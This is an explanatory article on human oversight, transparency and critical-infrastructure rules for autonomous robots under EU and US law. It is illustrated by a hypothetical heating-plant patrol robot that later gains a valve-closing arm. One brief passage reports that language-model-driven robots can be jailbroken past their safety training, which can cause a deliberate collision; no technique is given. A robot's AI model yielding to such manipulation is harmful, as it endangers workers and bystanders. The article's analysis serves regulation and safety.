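# Human oversight and transparency requirements for automated robotic systems

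## Robots, autonomy and the rules that apply to them

Human oversight and transparency requirements for automated robotic systems are meant to ensure that a person can watch, correct and stop the machine, and that people can find out what it did and why. An automated robotic system is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves or acts on them with little or no moment-to-moment human control. No single law covers all such machines. In the European Union, machinery law, the AI Act (the Union's general law on artificial intelligence), aviation law and road-vehicle law each cover some of them, and technical standards contain most of the engineering detail. Further duties can apply depending on where a robot works. Critical infrastructure, meaning the assets and systems that a society needs for vital functions such as power, water, transport and health, has its own legal tests and duties.

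### Kinds of robot

The usual starting point is *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that travels, handles objects or positions them. "Actuated" means that the mechanism has motors or other powered parts. Autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. Machines can have different degrees of autonomy, but a machine with none is not a robot under this definition. For example, ISO calls an arm that a person steers remotely throughout its operation a "robotic device".

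Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that the EU's Machinery Regulation does not use the word "robot" to define its scope. It covers machinery, which is roughly any assembly with a drive system and at least one moving part, put together for a specific application. Nearly every robot fits that description, including remotely operated arms. The exclusions matter more than the definition. They include certain vehicles, weapons, seagoing vessels and robots in nuclear facilities.

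Six kinds of robot come up repeatedly. The fenced industrial arm welds or stacks behind a barrier that keeps people out of reach. The arm that works beside people, often called a cobot, has no barrier, so safety depends on its speed and force. ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, addresses both. Mobile warehouse robots carry shelves or pallets across floors they may share with workers. A humanoid has a body, head and limbs and moves like a person. Drones and driverless vehicles are the other two kinds, and they have the most developed rules of their own.

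*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) compares the rules that apply to robots in the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. EU drone law distinguishes aircraft that a pilot flies remotely, "automatic" drones that follow a pre-planned route, and "autonomous" drones that find their own way, but it requires a responsible remote pilot for every flight. For cars, lawmakers rely on a scale from the engineering body SAE International that runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Under German law, the human in a Level 3 car is still the driver and must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the vehicle's "keeper" (roughly, its owner) is strictly liable for injuries. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes a company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, responsible in place of the driver while the car drives itself.

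### A patrol robot in a heating plant

A hypothetical but ordinary case illustrates the rules. A company burns gas to heat water and pipes the water to a town's homes. A four-wheeled robot patrols the boiler hall and pump rooms day and night, looks and listens for leaks, and reports them. It weighs 120 kg and has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace. A supervisor in the control room sees the robot's position and video on one screen, next to the screens for the plant, and can stop the robot over the plant's radio network.

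A moving body's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed. In this example, a 120 kg robot moving at 1.5 metres per second has ½ × 120 × 1.5² = 135 joules, about what a 14 kg sack gains in falling one metre. The robot travels another 1.5 metres for each second of delay before the brakes engage.

A year later the company adds a 30 kg arm that can close a valve. The robot now weighs 150 kg and carries about 169 joules of kinetic energy at full speed, only modestly more than before, but its mistakes can have much larger effects. Before, it could run into someone, miss a leak or report one that was not there. Now it can also cut off the town's heat in January by closing the wrong valve.

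The arm also makes the robot harder to classify. ISO sorts robots by intended use into industrial, service and medical. It lists inspection and surveillance among the professional tasks of service robots, so the patrol robot is a service robot even though it works in a plant. With the arm, it becomes what ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), a draft revision, calls a mobile manipulator. The 2021 edition counts the handling part of a mobile robot as an industrial robot when it does automation work in an industrial environment. The patrol robot may therefore have to meet two sets of safety standards, one for its base and one for its arm.

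### Sensing, deciding and acting

Every robot repeats a cycle, usually many times a second. Some sensors, such as the encoders that count wheel turns, measure the robot itself, while others, such as cameras, distance sensors and microphones, measure its surroundings. Software combines the readings, works out where the robot is on its map and what stands in the way, and picks the next movement. The controller then drives the motors, and the sensors measure the result in the next cycle. If a fitter steps out from behind a pump three metres ahead, the distance sensor returns a shorter reading, the software marks an obstacle on the planned path, and the controller brakes.

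In a conventional robot, an engineer wrote the rules for each decision, such as braking if anything is within two metres ahead. Another engineer can read that rule, test it at 1.9 and 2.1 metres, and say after an accident which condition failed. A learned model is a control or perception program whose behaviour comes from training on data. The newest type for robots, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction in ordinary words, then produces movement commands one after another, much as a chatbot produces text. It can cope with situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but an inspector can't point to a line of code as the reason the robot braked or failed to brake.

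Such a model works better when the plant closely resembles the training data. Perlo and colleagues describe the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to behave as intended in the physical world. They also report that robots built on language models inherit the models' vulnerability to "jailbreaking", in which someone words a request to get past the safety training. Jailbreaking a robot can lead to a deliberate collision.

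*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), calls it a common mistake to assume that a model will reliably flag the situations it cannot handle. Automated systems often cannot assess the limits of their own abilities, and even one that registers high uncertainty may carry on unless its designers built in an explicit way to hand over control. One of the paper's examples is a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. Steam in a pump room could cause a similar failure in a patrol robot's camera.

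Some models stop learning when they leave the factory, but others keep learning in service, and a robot that does so can drift away from the risk assessment on which its approval rests. The Machinery Regulation therefore requires a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" to stay within a defined task and movement space. Mahler doubts that this will be simple to apply, because the user, rather than the maker, often decides what a robot does and where, and these choices keep changing. For example, he says that adding an arm, as the heating company did, may require a wider definition of the task and movement space.

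### Where the person stands

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Four common phrases describe how that person relates to the machine. Three appear in the European Commission's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. *Human Where?* (Anderson and Fort, 2022) traces the history of these and of a fourth, human out of the loop, and examines the ethical assumptions behind them.

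- Human in the loop: the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. The plant robot finds a leak, drives to the valve and waits there until the supervisor confirms the closure.
- Human on the loop: the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. A drone flies its own inspection route along a pipeline, and its remote pilot can call it back.
- Human out of the loop: the machine acts and no person is in a position to intervene in time. A driverless car brakes for a child who runs into the road.
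- Human in command: a person decides whether, where and when to use the machine at all. A warehouse manager takes the humanoids out of the busy aisles after one of them falls.

Writers use the last phrase inconsistently, and some mean by it a person who takes part in every decision. A larger problem is that people apply these labels to whole machines, when they fit single actions much better. The heating plant's second robot waits for approval before it touches a valve, patrols while the supervisor watches, and brakes for a fitter before anyone in the control room could react. The plant manager can also keep it out of the boiler hall during repairs. All four arrangements apply to the robot at once, so a rule that merely requires "a human in the loop" does not specify which of the robot's actions it covers.

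A person at the controls cannot always override the robot. The ISO draft describes a semi-autonomous mode in which the robot's program and a person's inputs jointly determine the motion. The person may override the program, for instance to steer, or the program may override the person to avoid a collision. Giving the program priority is sensible if the supervisor is about to drive the robot into someone the camera does not show, but dangerous if a false obstacle reading keeps the robot from leaving a room that is filling with steam. A designer therefore has to decide for each function whether the person or the program takes priority.

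### Laws, standards and conformity assessment

The rules for robots come in three layers. Laws are binding and mostly state what results are required. Technical standards, written by committees of engineers and other specialists, supply the measurements, limits and tests, but are not binding on their own. Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a maker or an outside body shows that a product meets the legal requirements.

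The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, lists essential health and safety requirements and leaves the technical solution to the manufacturer. For example, autonomous mobile machinery must either keep to a specified zone or be able to detect obstacles, depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment. The regulation does not specify how small an obstacle the robot must detect or how reliably it must do so, but a standard can.

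A standard gains legal force in Europe through a fixed process. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard that covers particular requirements of a law. Their committees write it, often starting from an ISO text. If the Commission accepts it, it becomes a harmonised standard once a reference to it is published in the EU's Official Journal. A maker who follows the standard enjoys a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat the product as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A maker may choose another solution but must then prove that it meets the requirements. Few companies want that burden, so harmonised standards settle much of what the law demands in practice, even though they are voluntary. Standards without this link to the law are weaker. Perlo and colleagues make this point about the 7000 series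 on transparency and ethics from IEEE, an engineers' association, whose effect is limited because it is voluntary.

After the assessment, the maker puts the CE mark on the machine and can sell it throughout the EU. Makers can assess many machines themselves, but some riskier ones must go to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated for this work. According to Mahler, these include machines in which self-evolving, machine-learning software ensures a safety function, which is one meant to prevent or reduce harm, such as stopping when a person comes too close. If the patrol robot's braking depended on such software, a notified body would have to assess the robot.

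The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, largely removes machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements and requires the Commission to add matching ones to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a briefing from EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe, notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until they do, makers may rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act and still benefit from the presumption of conformity for their machines.

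The European standard on human oversight, published in Britain as BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was still a draft for comment at the end of July 2026. According to BSI, it will contain requirements as well as guidance. It is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to settle how a supervisor should watch a 150 kg machine near a valve. An international counterpart, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), had also reached only the draft stage by November 2025, and it offers guidance alone. Without a harmonised standard, a robot maker has to argue from the law's general wording.

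### Three audiences for transparency

Transparency rules are hard to judge without knowing whom they are meant to inform. The supervisor needs a little information at the right moment. According to Mahler, under the Machinery Regulation an autonomous machine should communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including what it will do next and why. The EDPS recommends that automated systems also give a confidence score and a clear rationale. In the heating plant, that might be one line on the screen: "Probable leak at pump 4, confidence 80%, request to close valve 12."

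An investigator or regulator comes later, has more time and needs much more information. To establish why the robot closed valve 21 instead, they can't rely on a line that vanished from the screen an hour ago. They need a stored record of what the sensors registered, what the software chose and what the supervisor did, with matching times. The Machinery Regulation provides for data on safety-related decisions, but only to demonstrate the machine's compliance when an authority makes a justified request. Mahler notes that the same data would matter to anyone seeking compensation after an accident, and that access could be difficult.

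A bystander has no screen or training, and perhaps two seconds to react to a robot. The Regulation requires robots to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", through words or through gestures, facial expressions and body movement. Mahler observes that this wording implicitly treats robots as human, and that "people" and "operators" may be too few categories, since a hospital robot also meets patients and their families. Robots' cameras also affect bystanders, and Perlo and colleagues ask how someone in a public place could opt out of a robot's data collection or find out who receives the data. US drone rules address a small part of this by requiring every drone to broadcast its identity, location and altitude.

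A design that works for one audience may not work for another. Even if the heating company kept a perfect log and gave its supervisor an excellent screen, a contractor who met the robot in a pump room at night would not know whether it had detected her. She would know if the robot had a lamp that changed colour when it detected a person, and she could learn who holds the video from a notice printed on its side.

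## When a robot counts as critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure law is built around services such as power, water, heat and hospital care, and it applies to machines through their role in those services. Neither the European Union nor the United States lists robots as critical infrastructure. A robot can come under the rules because the state has designated its owner as a critical operator, or because its software protects an essential service so directly that the software counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the most heavily regulated category of systems the Act allows. Some people would treat robots, or at least large fleets of them, as critical in their own right.

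### Sectors and designated operators

The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2022), usually called the Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive. The European Commission (2026) describes its purpose as keeping essential services running through any hazard, whether natural or man-made, accidental or intentional. It covers eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and food. Energy includes district heating, so the company with the patrol robot could qualify as a critical entity.

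Each member state decides which organisations in the listed sectors are "critical entities". To qualify, an organisation must also provide an essential service, have its infrastructure in that country, and be one whose failure would cause significant disruption. Authorities consider how many people use the service, which other sectors depend on it, how severe and long-lasting the effects of an interruption would be, and whether alternatives exist. A company that heats 40,000 homes with no backup is therefore much more likely to qualify than one that heats 900 homes that have backup electric heaters. The directive sets no EU-wide threshold for the number of homes, so two member states may classify similar companies differently.

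Governments had until 17 July 2026 to make these decisions. Agence Europe's *Critical infrastructures; Commission publishes guidelines to help Member States implement 2022 directive* reported in September 2025 that most governments had yet to implement the directive at all. Once designated, a company must assess its risks and take measures to keep its service running.

A 2001 US statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, or public health or safety. President Obama listed sixteen critical infrastructure sectors in a 2013 directive, and President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22 kept them in April 2024. They include energy, water, transportation, health care, dams and critical manufacturing. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a review of critical infrastructure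 policy that covered this memorandum. The list is easier to change than the definition, because a president can replace a memorandum but only Congress can change a statute. Listing a sector mainly determines which federal agency works with it, and does not by itself impose safety duties on the sector's machines.

### The test in the AI Act

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways an AI system can count as high-risk under the AI Act. The first covers AI in products that need an outside conformity assessment under product law. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III to the Act. Point 2 of that list, on critical infrastructure, covers AI systems meant to serve as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

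That list is much shorter than the CER Directive's and omits hospitals, railways, food and banking. A robot that carries medicines around a designated hospital is outside point 2 even if the hospital depends on it. Product law may still apply to the robot.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, distils three conditions from the Commission's draft. All must be met:

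1. The AI is intended for use as a safety component.
2. The use concerns the management and operation of one of the listed services.
3. The organisation that uses the AI is a designated critical entity under the CER Directive.

The first condition is the hardest to apply. The Act defines a safety component as a part that fulfils a safety function for a product or AI system, or whose failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of people or property. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that a component can therefore qualify by either its purpose or the consequences of its failure. Software that makes a robot brake for people qualifies by purpose. Software that picks the quickest route through a plant has no safety purpose, but it can qualify by consequence if a bad route would send the robot into a worker.

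For critical infrastructure, the draft takes a narrower view. According to McCann FitzGerald, the system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure against risks of physical harm or property damage. The draft names six ways of doing so:

- monitoring and detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm
- detecting maintenance needs that may directly compromise physical integrity if nobody deals with them
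- preventing harm by directly protecting the infrastructure
- controlling or limiting harm
- mitigating the consequences of harm
- controlling or supervising another system that performs a safety function

Systems that only inform, organise or optimise are outside the scope, and so are systems used solely for cybersecurity.

The word "directly" excludes some systems whose errors could still cause harm. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of worked examples, excludes AI that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could affect the grid's stability and disrupt the supply, but it considers the link to harm not direct enough.

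Other examples are difficult to reconcile. AI that recognises overweight loads on a weak bridge is in scope, although the Commission says the bridge can be managed without it and compares it to an emergency button. AI for predictive maintenance of roads is out of scope, partly because the road system can function without it. Being dispensable counts towards classification in one case and against it in the other. The examples make better sense if a system can be dispensable for operation but not for safety, so that the important question is whether anything else would catch the danger. A bridge can carry traffic without the load detector, but perhaps nothing else would warn of an overload. The maintenance tool is one of several precautions, and the others still work if it fails.

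An AI system remains high-risk even if a person checks its output. Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, explains that human involvement changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which it works. The Act exempts some listed systems that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks. McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use for infrastructure, because a system that directly protects a plant by definition does more than such tasks.

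### The patrol robot that only detects

The heating company's first robot closely matches one of the European Commission's examples. The Commission says point 2 does not cover the AI in autonomously moving robots that make "regular, predefined patrols" in heating plants. It reasons that such AI "lacks a safety function" because it can only detect, and cannot take preventive measures, intervene in operations, correct a malfunction or avert a danger.

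The result is clear, but the reasoning is weak. The draft lists detection first among its six safety functions. AI used as a pressure sensor in a drinking-water network is in scope, even though a pressure sensor only detects. The bridge system cannot physically remove a lorry from a bridge either.

The Commission's example of AI that warns a grid control centre about coming outages gives a better reason for the exclusion. That system is out of scope because it is one precaution among several and because a false warning causes no outage. The same is probably true of most patrol robots. If the boiler hall has fixed gas detectors that shut off the burners, a leak that the robot misses will usually trigger them. But suppose the company finds that the robot detects leaks better and removes the fixed detectors to save on maintenance. A missed leak could then lead directly to an explosion. The Commission's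 wording would still exclude the robot because it only detects, but the pressure-sensor example suggests that it is in scope. An operator in that position would be unwise to rely on the exclusion.

### The drone at the fence

The same page puts perimeter protection in scope, listing camera, radar and drone control systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. "Drone control" could mean software that flies the operator's own drones along the fence or software that deals with other people's drones, but both would serve to keep intruders from the equipment.

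A drone that patrols the fence of an electricity substation and follows anyone who climbs over has a protective purpose and serves the electricity supply. If the network company is a designated critical entity, the drone meets all three conditions. If the same drone guards the substation of a small company that the state has not designated, it fails the third condition and its AI is outside point 2.

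A fence camera and the patrol robot both do nothing more than detect, but the Commission appears to treat watching for intruders as protection in itself and looking for leaks as gathering information. The robot's task therefore matters more than its equipment. If the heating company has its patrol robot use the same camera to look for intruders at night, the robot begins to resemble the drone. But a drone that photographs a gas pipeline to predict when it will need repair resembles the Commission's example of a predictive maintenance tool for pipelines, which is out of scope because separate safety systems continue to operate.

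### The robot that can close a valve

The Commission's main reason for leaving out the patrol robot does not apply to the second robot, because its arm lets it intervene in operations. Closing a valve may well avert a danger, but whether the robot meets the first condition depends on why the company wants the valve closed.

Suppose the arm is meant to isolate burst pipes. Closing valve 12 stops scalding water from spraying into a pump room where someone may be working. Because the arm is meant to mitigate harm, the AI that decides on the closure or carries it out is a safety component.

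Suppose instead that the company uses the arm only to balance the flow of hot water between streets and burn less gas. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 6 of the AI Act in July 2026, and two of the new paragraphs bear on whether the arm's AI is a safety component. Under one, AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or convenience is not a safety component. Under the other, which takes precedence, AI is still a safety component if its failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety.

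So the company has to consider the arm's worst mistakes. Closing the wrong valve might raise the pressure in a boiler or send hot water into a pipe that a fitter has opened. These are direct dangers, and the override applies to them even if the arm's only job is to save gas. The arm might also leave the town without heat in January. Cold homes can kill frail people, but the harm takes hours or days to develop and depends on the weather and on who owns a heater. The Commission would probably call this link indirect, judging by the grid forecast example. But the amendment doesn't require the danger to be direct, so the point is open to argument.

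Oddly, the definition of a safety component covers danger to property, but the override mentions only health and safety. The exclusion for optimisation may therefore still apply to an energy-saving arm that could ruin a pump but not harm anyone.

Addleshaw Goddard notes that purpose depends on the instructions, technical documents and sales material together, and that a disclaimer does not help if the marketing encourages high-risk uses. The company therefore cannot settle the matter by declaring that the arm is for saving gas, and a brochure that shows the arm shutting off a burst pipe would be hard to reconcile with that claim. The supervisor's approval before each closure is valuable for safety, but it does not change the result.

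The maker might argue that only the model that moves the robot's arm is high-risk, and not the models that detect leaks and plan the route. Modulos' *EU AI Act Annex III Draft Guidelines* (2026), a detailed commentary by a company that sells compliance software, quotes a passage of the draft that addresses this argument. When several AI systems form a larger one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision, the Commission would assess the combination as a single system. Parts that serve a genuinely separate function can be left out of that assessment. The leak detector triggers the arm to close the valve, so it belongs to the same system as the arm, but a program that schedules battery charging probably does not.

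Heating is a listed service, which satisfies the second condition. The third depends on designation. The same robot could be high-risk in a city whose heating company is a critical entity but fall outside point 2 in the next town, where the company is too small to be designated. The robot's maker may not know which customers are designated. McCann FitzGerald reports that under the draft, operators need not tell their AI suppliers about their designation and can instead require high-risk compliance in their purchasing documents. A maker that sells to many heating plants will probably find it easier to build one version that meets the stricter rules.

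In the running example, the heating company added the arm itself. A user that changes the intended purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the legal role of provider and the maker's duties. Under the July amendments, the original maker must then supply information and reasonable technical access, including known limitations and failure modes. But the European Union exempts a maker that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, and any careful maker of patrol robots will say this in the manual. The heating company could then be responsible for a learned model that it did not train and has no right to inspect.

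### How firm the conditions are

The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June. It later extended the consultation to 23 July, according to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, which still describes the text as a draft. The guidelines would not be binding even if adopted. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) state that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

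Two of the three conditions, the need for a safety component and the list of services, come from the Act itself, so guidelines cannot remove them. The July regulation kept the idea of a safety component but changed its details. It added the new paragraphs to Article 6 and specified that a part has a "safety function" if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. The Commission wrote its examples before these changes took effect, so it will need to check them against the new wording.

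The designation requirement has a much weaker legal basis. Modulos argues that the requirement, which it finds in paragraph 190 of the draft, is "not obviously inside" the Act's definition of critical infrastructure. The argument has merit because Article 3(62) borrows the CER Directive's definition, which covers any asset, facility, equipment, network or system that is necessary for an essential service. That definition does not mention whether a government has designated the owner, and the July regulation left it unchanged.

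The Commission's reading is easier to apply, because a company can check whether it has been designated but may struggle to judge whether its own pumps are "necessary" to society. It also spares small operators. However, it makes the scope of an EU-wide safety law depend on how quickly national officials work through their lists. Modulos observed in May 2026 that many utilities had not yet been designated. It adds that a provider relying on the draft could satisfy the Commission and still lose before a national authority or a court. For the valve robot, the cautious course is to assume that it can count as critical infrastructure without a designation. The rules for Annex III systems do not apply until 2 December 2027, so there is time to prepare.

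The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes a consultation that drew 547 responses. Several respondents asked for point 2 to cover, besides safety components, a broader range of systems integral to the reliability and continuity of infrastructure. This change would cover a robot able to interrupt the heat supply to homes, because such a robot affects continuity. It could also cover robots with no protective function, such as a fleet that carries spare parts around a power station.

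The Commission promised only to monitor the matter. It can add uses to Annex III on its own, but only if they pose a risk at least as great as that of the uses already listed. In its report, the Commission says the risk must be demonstrable and comparable, and that novelty or public concern alone is not enough. Many member states told the Commission they saw no need for changes yet, since the existing high-risk rules had not started to apply.

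### Robots as infrastructure in their own right

All these tests apply to one operator or one AI system at a time. They work well enough for a single robot in one plant. The case for a separate designation is strongest for fleets, because robots that share software can fail together.

Suppose a maker has 500 robots at work in heating plants, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping on any given day. If the faults are independent, one robot stops every two days on average, and the chance that ten or more stop on the same day is less than one in a billion. Now suppose the faults come from something the robots share, such as a software update or a server, which also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing each day. The average number of stoppages is the same, but now all 500 robots stop on the same day, about once every three years. When one robot breaks down, a plant manager can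 borrow another or send someone on patrol, but nobody can borrow 500 robots at once. Driverless taxi fleets have already had mass stoppages of this kind.

The harm depends on how much the plants rely on the robots. In the first year, the heating company's staff can still walk the rounds. After ten years, the company may no longer employ anyone who knows the rounds. By then the robot may be necessary equipment for an essential service. If so, it would fit the CER Directive's definition of critical infrastructure without any new law, and the operator would have to take it into account in its risk assessment.

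Robot manufacturing is not among the directive's eleven sectors, even though a robot maker's software may be the one thing that 200 heating plants have in common. No single plant can see how many others depend on the same server. Machinery law does not fill this gap. Stopping is the safe response to a fault for most machines, because a stationary robot cannot run into anyone, but a stop may itself be an emergency for a town that depends on the robots.

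Another argument is that robots are safety critical, meaning that their failure can injure or kill. Robotics professor Alan Winfield makes this argument in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017). He would apply the label to a wide range of autonomous systems, including robots, drones and driverless cars, and says that the tools to assure their safety barely exist. His concern is reasonable, but a machine can be safety critical without society depending on it, as a circular saw is. Danger to bystanders justifies good brakes, tests and accident investigation, whereas critical infrastructure status addresses the loss of a service.

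Winfield's list also shows how broadly such a label can apply. It includes search engines, because false information can cause serious harm if enough people believe it. Designating robots in general as critical infrastructure would likewise cover mobile warehouse shelves, robotic lawnmowers and vacuum cleaners, and authorities would have less time for the few machines that a town depends on.

Another objection is cost. Modulos estimates that a large company needs 18 to 24 months to list its AI systems, classify them and set up the documents and controls for the high-risk rules. Modulos sells compliance software, so it has an interest in a high estimate, but the work is clearly substantial, and much of it is the same for one robot as for fifty. A small heating company might decide to do without the robot and keep sending people into hot pump rooms at night, which would make the plant less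 safe.

Existing product law also covers many of the concerns about a single robot. The Machinery Regulation's requirements for obstacle detection and learned safety software apply whether or not the owner operates critical infrastructure, so a second set of rules for the same features would add paperwork but little protection.

These objections are convincing against designating all robots, but much less so against designating large suppliers. A narrower rule could apply to a company whose software runs robots at many designated operators, if those operators could not maintain their service for, say, two days without the robots. This would exclude robot lawnmowers and nearly all small makers. Governments would need records of which essential services use which supplier's robots, and they mostly lack these at present. Without them, nobody can say whether any robot maker would already fall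 under the rule.

### Defining a robot by shape or by autonomy

Any rule aimed at robots has to define them, and lawmakers have found this difficult. Alden and Michael (2026), in *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, argue that laws should define robots by their autonomy rather than their shape. Both are research fellows at the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank.

Alden and Michael's main example is the Humanoid ROBOT Act, a bill that Senators Cassidy and Coons introduced in November 2025 to reduce the national security risk from humanoid robots made in certain countries. The senators did not want the bill to cover vacuum cleaners, driverless cars or fixed industrial arms, so they defined a humanoid by its body, as a robot with a head, torso, arms and legs, or "any configuration that resembles a human silhouette". They ask what this means for the two-armed robots on wheels that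 have become popular over the past year, which some people in the industry call "mermaids". A court would have to decide whether a torso on a wheeled base has a human silhouette, yet a mermaid can leak data or let in a remote intruder just as easily as a robot with legs.

The proposed GUARD Act of 2026 has a similar problem. It would require US intelligence agencies to assess whether certain humanoid and four-legged robots belong on the Federal Communications Commission's Covered List, which identifies equipment that the US government considers a security risk. The bill defines these robots as ones that move on "2 or 4 articulated limbs", which leaves out robots with six legs.

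The heating plant's two robots show that shape is a poor guide to risk. Neither has legs or looks like a person, so both would fall outside the two bills, even though one robot can shut off a town's heat. If the company put the detect-only robot on four legs so that it could climb stairs, that robot would fit the GUARD Act's description, although it still couldn't operate a valve.

Alden and Michael are right that definitions based on the bodies of today's robots will quickly become outdated. But autonomy is harder to use as a basis for definitions than their slogan, "Regulate autonomy, not anatomy", suggests. They acknowledge that the ISO vocabulary standard gives little guidance on how to measure it. To fill this gap, they have published a classification framework with definitions that legislators can adopt. A software update can also change a robot's autonomy overnight, whereas an inspector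 can check its physical form by looking at it.

More importantly, the robots in these two bills are a security risk because their cameras, microphones and network connections make data theft and remote intrusion possible, not because they are autonomous. An arm that a person steers from a distance has no autonomy in ISO's sense, but an intruder who took over the connection could still use it to look around the plant and close a valve. A security law limited to autonomous machines would not cover that arm. A law about supervision, by contrast, has good reason to depend on autonomy, since a machine that can act by itself needs someone to watch it. For critical infrastructure, the useful facts are what the machine can physically do to the service and how long the service can run without it.

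## Duties of essential-service operators that use robots

An essential-service operator is responsible for its service, whatever machines it uses. Under the CER Directive, a designated company has nine months to assess what could interrupt its service, and must then adopt a plan to prevent, withstand and recover from interruptions. The directive does not mention robots, but the heating company's valve robot can cut off a town's heat. The assessment therefore has to cover the robot, and the plan has to include a way to restore the heat without it.

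Some newer laws and guidance deal directly with AI in infrastructure, but they differ on whether an operator must be able to run its plant without the AI.

### Montana's Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits regulation. It treats the use of computers and software as part of the constitutional rights to property and free expression. The state and its cities may restrict lawful use only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a "compelling government interest". According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), this is the strictest test US courts apply to laws, and governments find it very hard to meet. The governor signed the Act on 16 April 2025, and it took effect immediately.

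One section of the Montana Act places a duty on operators of critical infrastructure facilities. State law lists 22 categories of these facilities, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks. The bill as introduced set much stricter terms for these operators than the Act that passed.

| | Bill as introduced | Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Any machine-learning system that controls all or part of a facility | Only "critical" AI, which makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision" |
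| Switching off | The operator must be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time" | No such duty |
| Running without the AI | A fallback mechanism and a redundancy and mitigation plan | No such duty |
| Policy | The operator must implement a risk management policy, review it every year and test it | The operator must develop a "reasonable" policy that considers a recognised framework |
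| Timing | The duties apply whenever AI has control | The operator writes the policy after deployment, with no deadline |

With this change, an operator no longer has to show that its plant works without the AI. If the heating plant were in Montana, the introduced bill would have required the company to test its fallback plan, for example by taking the robot out of service one night and sending a fitter to close valve 12 by hand. Such a test can reveal that the handwheel has rusted solid or that nobody on the night shift knows where the valve is. Under the Act, the company can install the robot before writing a policy and does not have to test the policy.

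The frameworks only partly make up for this. The one from the US standards agency NIST recommends a way to disengage or deactivate AI that does not perform as intended, but the Act only requires operators to consider the framework. A plan prepared under federal requirements also counts as compliance, even if it does not deal with AI. Another listed framework, "ISO/IEC 4200", is apparently an error for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI within an organisation. Neither version sets a penalty or requires an agency to check compliance.

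The Act does not define "consequential decision." Colorado's 2024 law on AI discrimination used the same term for decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. Closing a valve that serves thousands of homes plainly has consequences, but an operator could argue that the legislature meant decisions about individual people.

The bill as introduced listed the ability to shut down an AI and return a facility to human control as a compelling government interest. The Act instead lists the development of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a city could still defend a future rule that requires an off switch, but it would now have to prove the interest in court. The Act does give governments more room in one respect, by dropping the condition that the interest concern public health or safety.

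The original duty had faults, but none of them was a reason to drop the tested fallback plan. It did not define "reasonable" time, and "human control" makes little sense for functions that no person could perform fast enough. Switching off an AI can also interrupt the service, although the bill did tell operators to consider that. The legislature could have fixed these problems by allowing a return to conventional automation and setting a time limit for each type of plant.

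### Similar bills in other states

Others have copied Montana's approach. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which drafts model bills for state legislators, offers a *Right to Compute Act* with a nearly identical list of compelling interests. A similar New Hampshire bill did not become law in 2026, and Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) lists it as sent to interim study.

Ohio's bill is further along. A committee sent an amended version to the full House on 10 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act*, but the House had not passed it by August. The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* repeats Montana's mistaken ISO number and also does not require operators to be able to shut down the AI. Its policy requirement is firmer, though, because operators would have to implement a policy that conforms to a recognised framework,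 either before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards.

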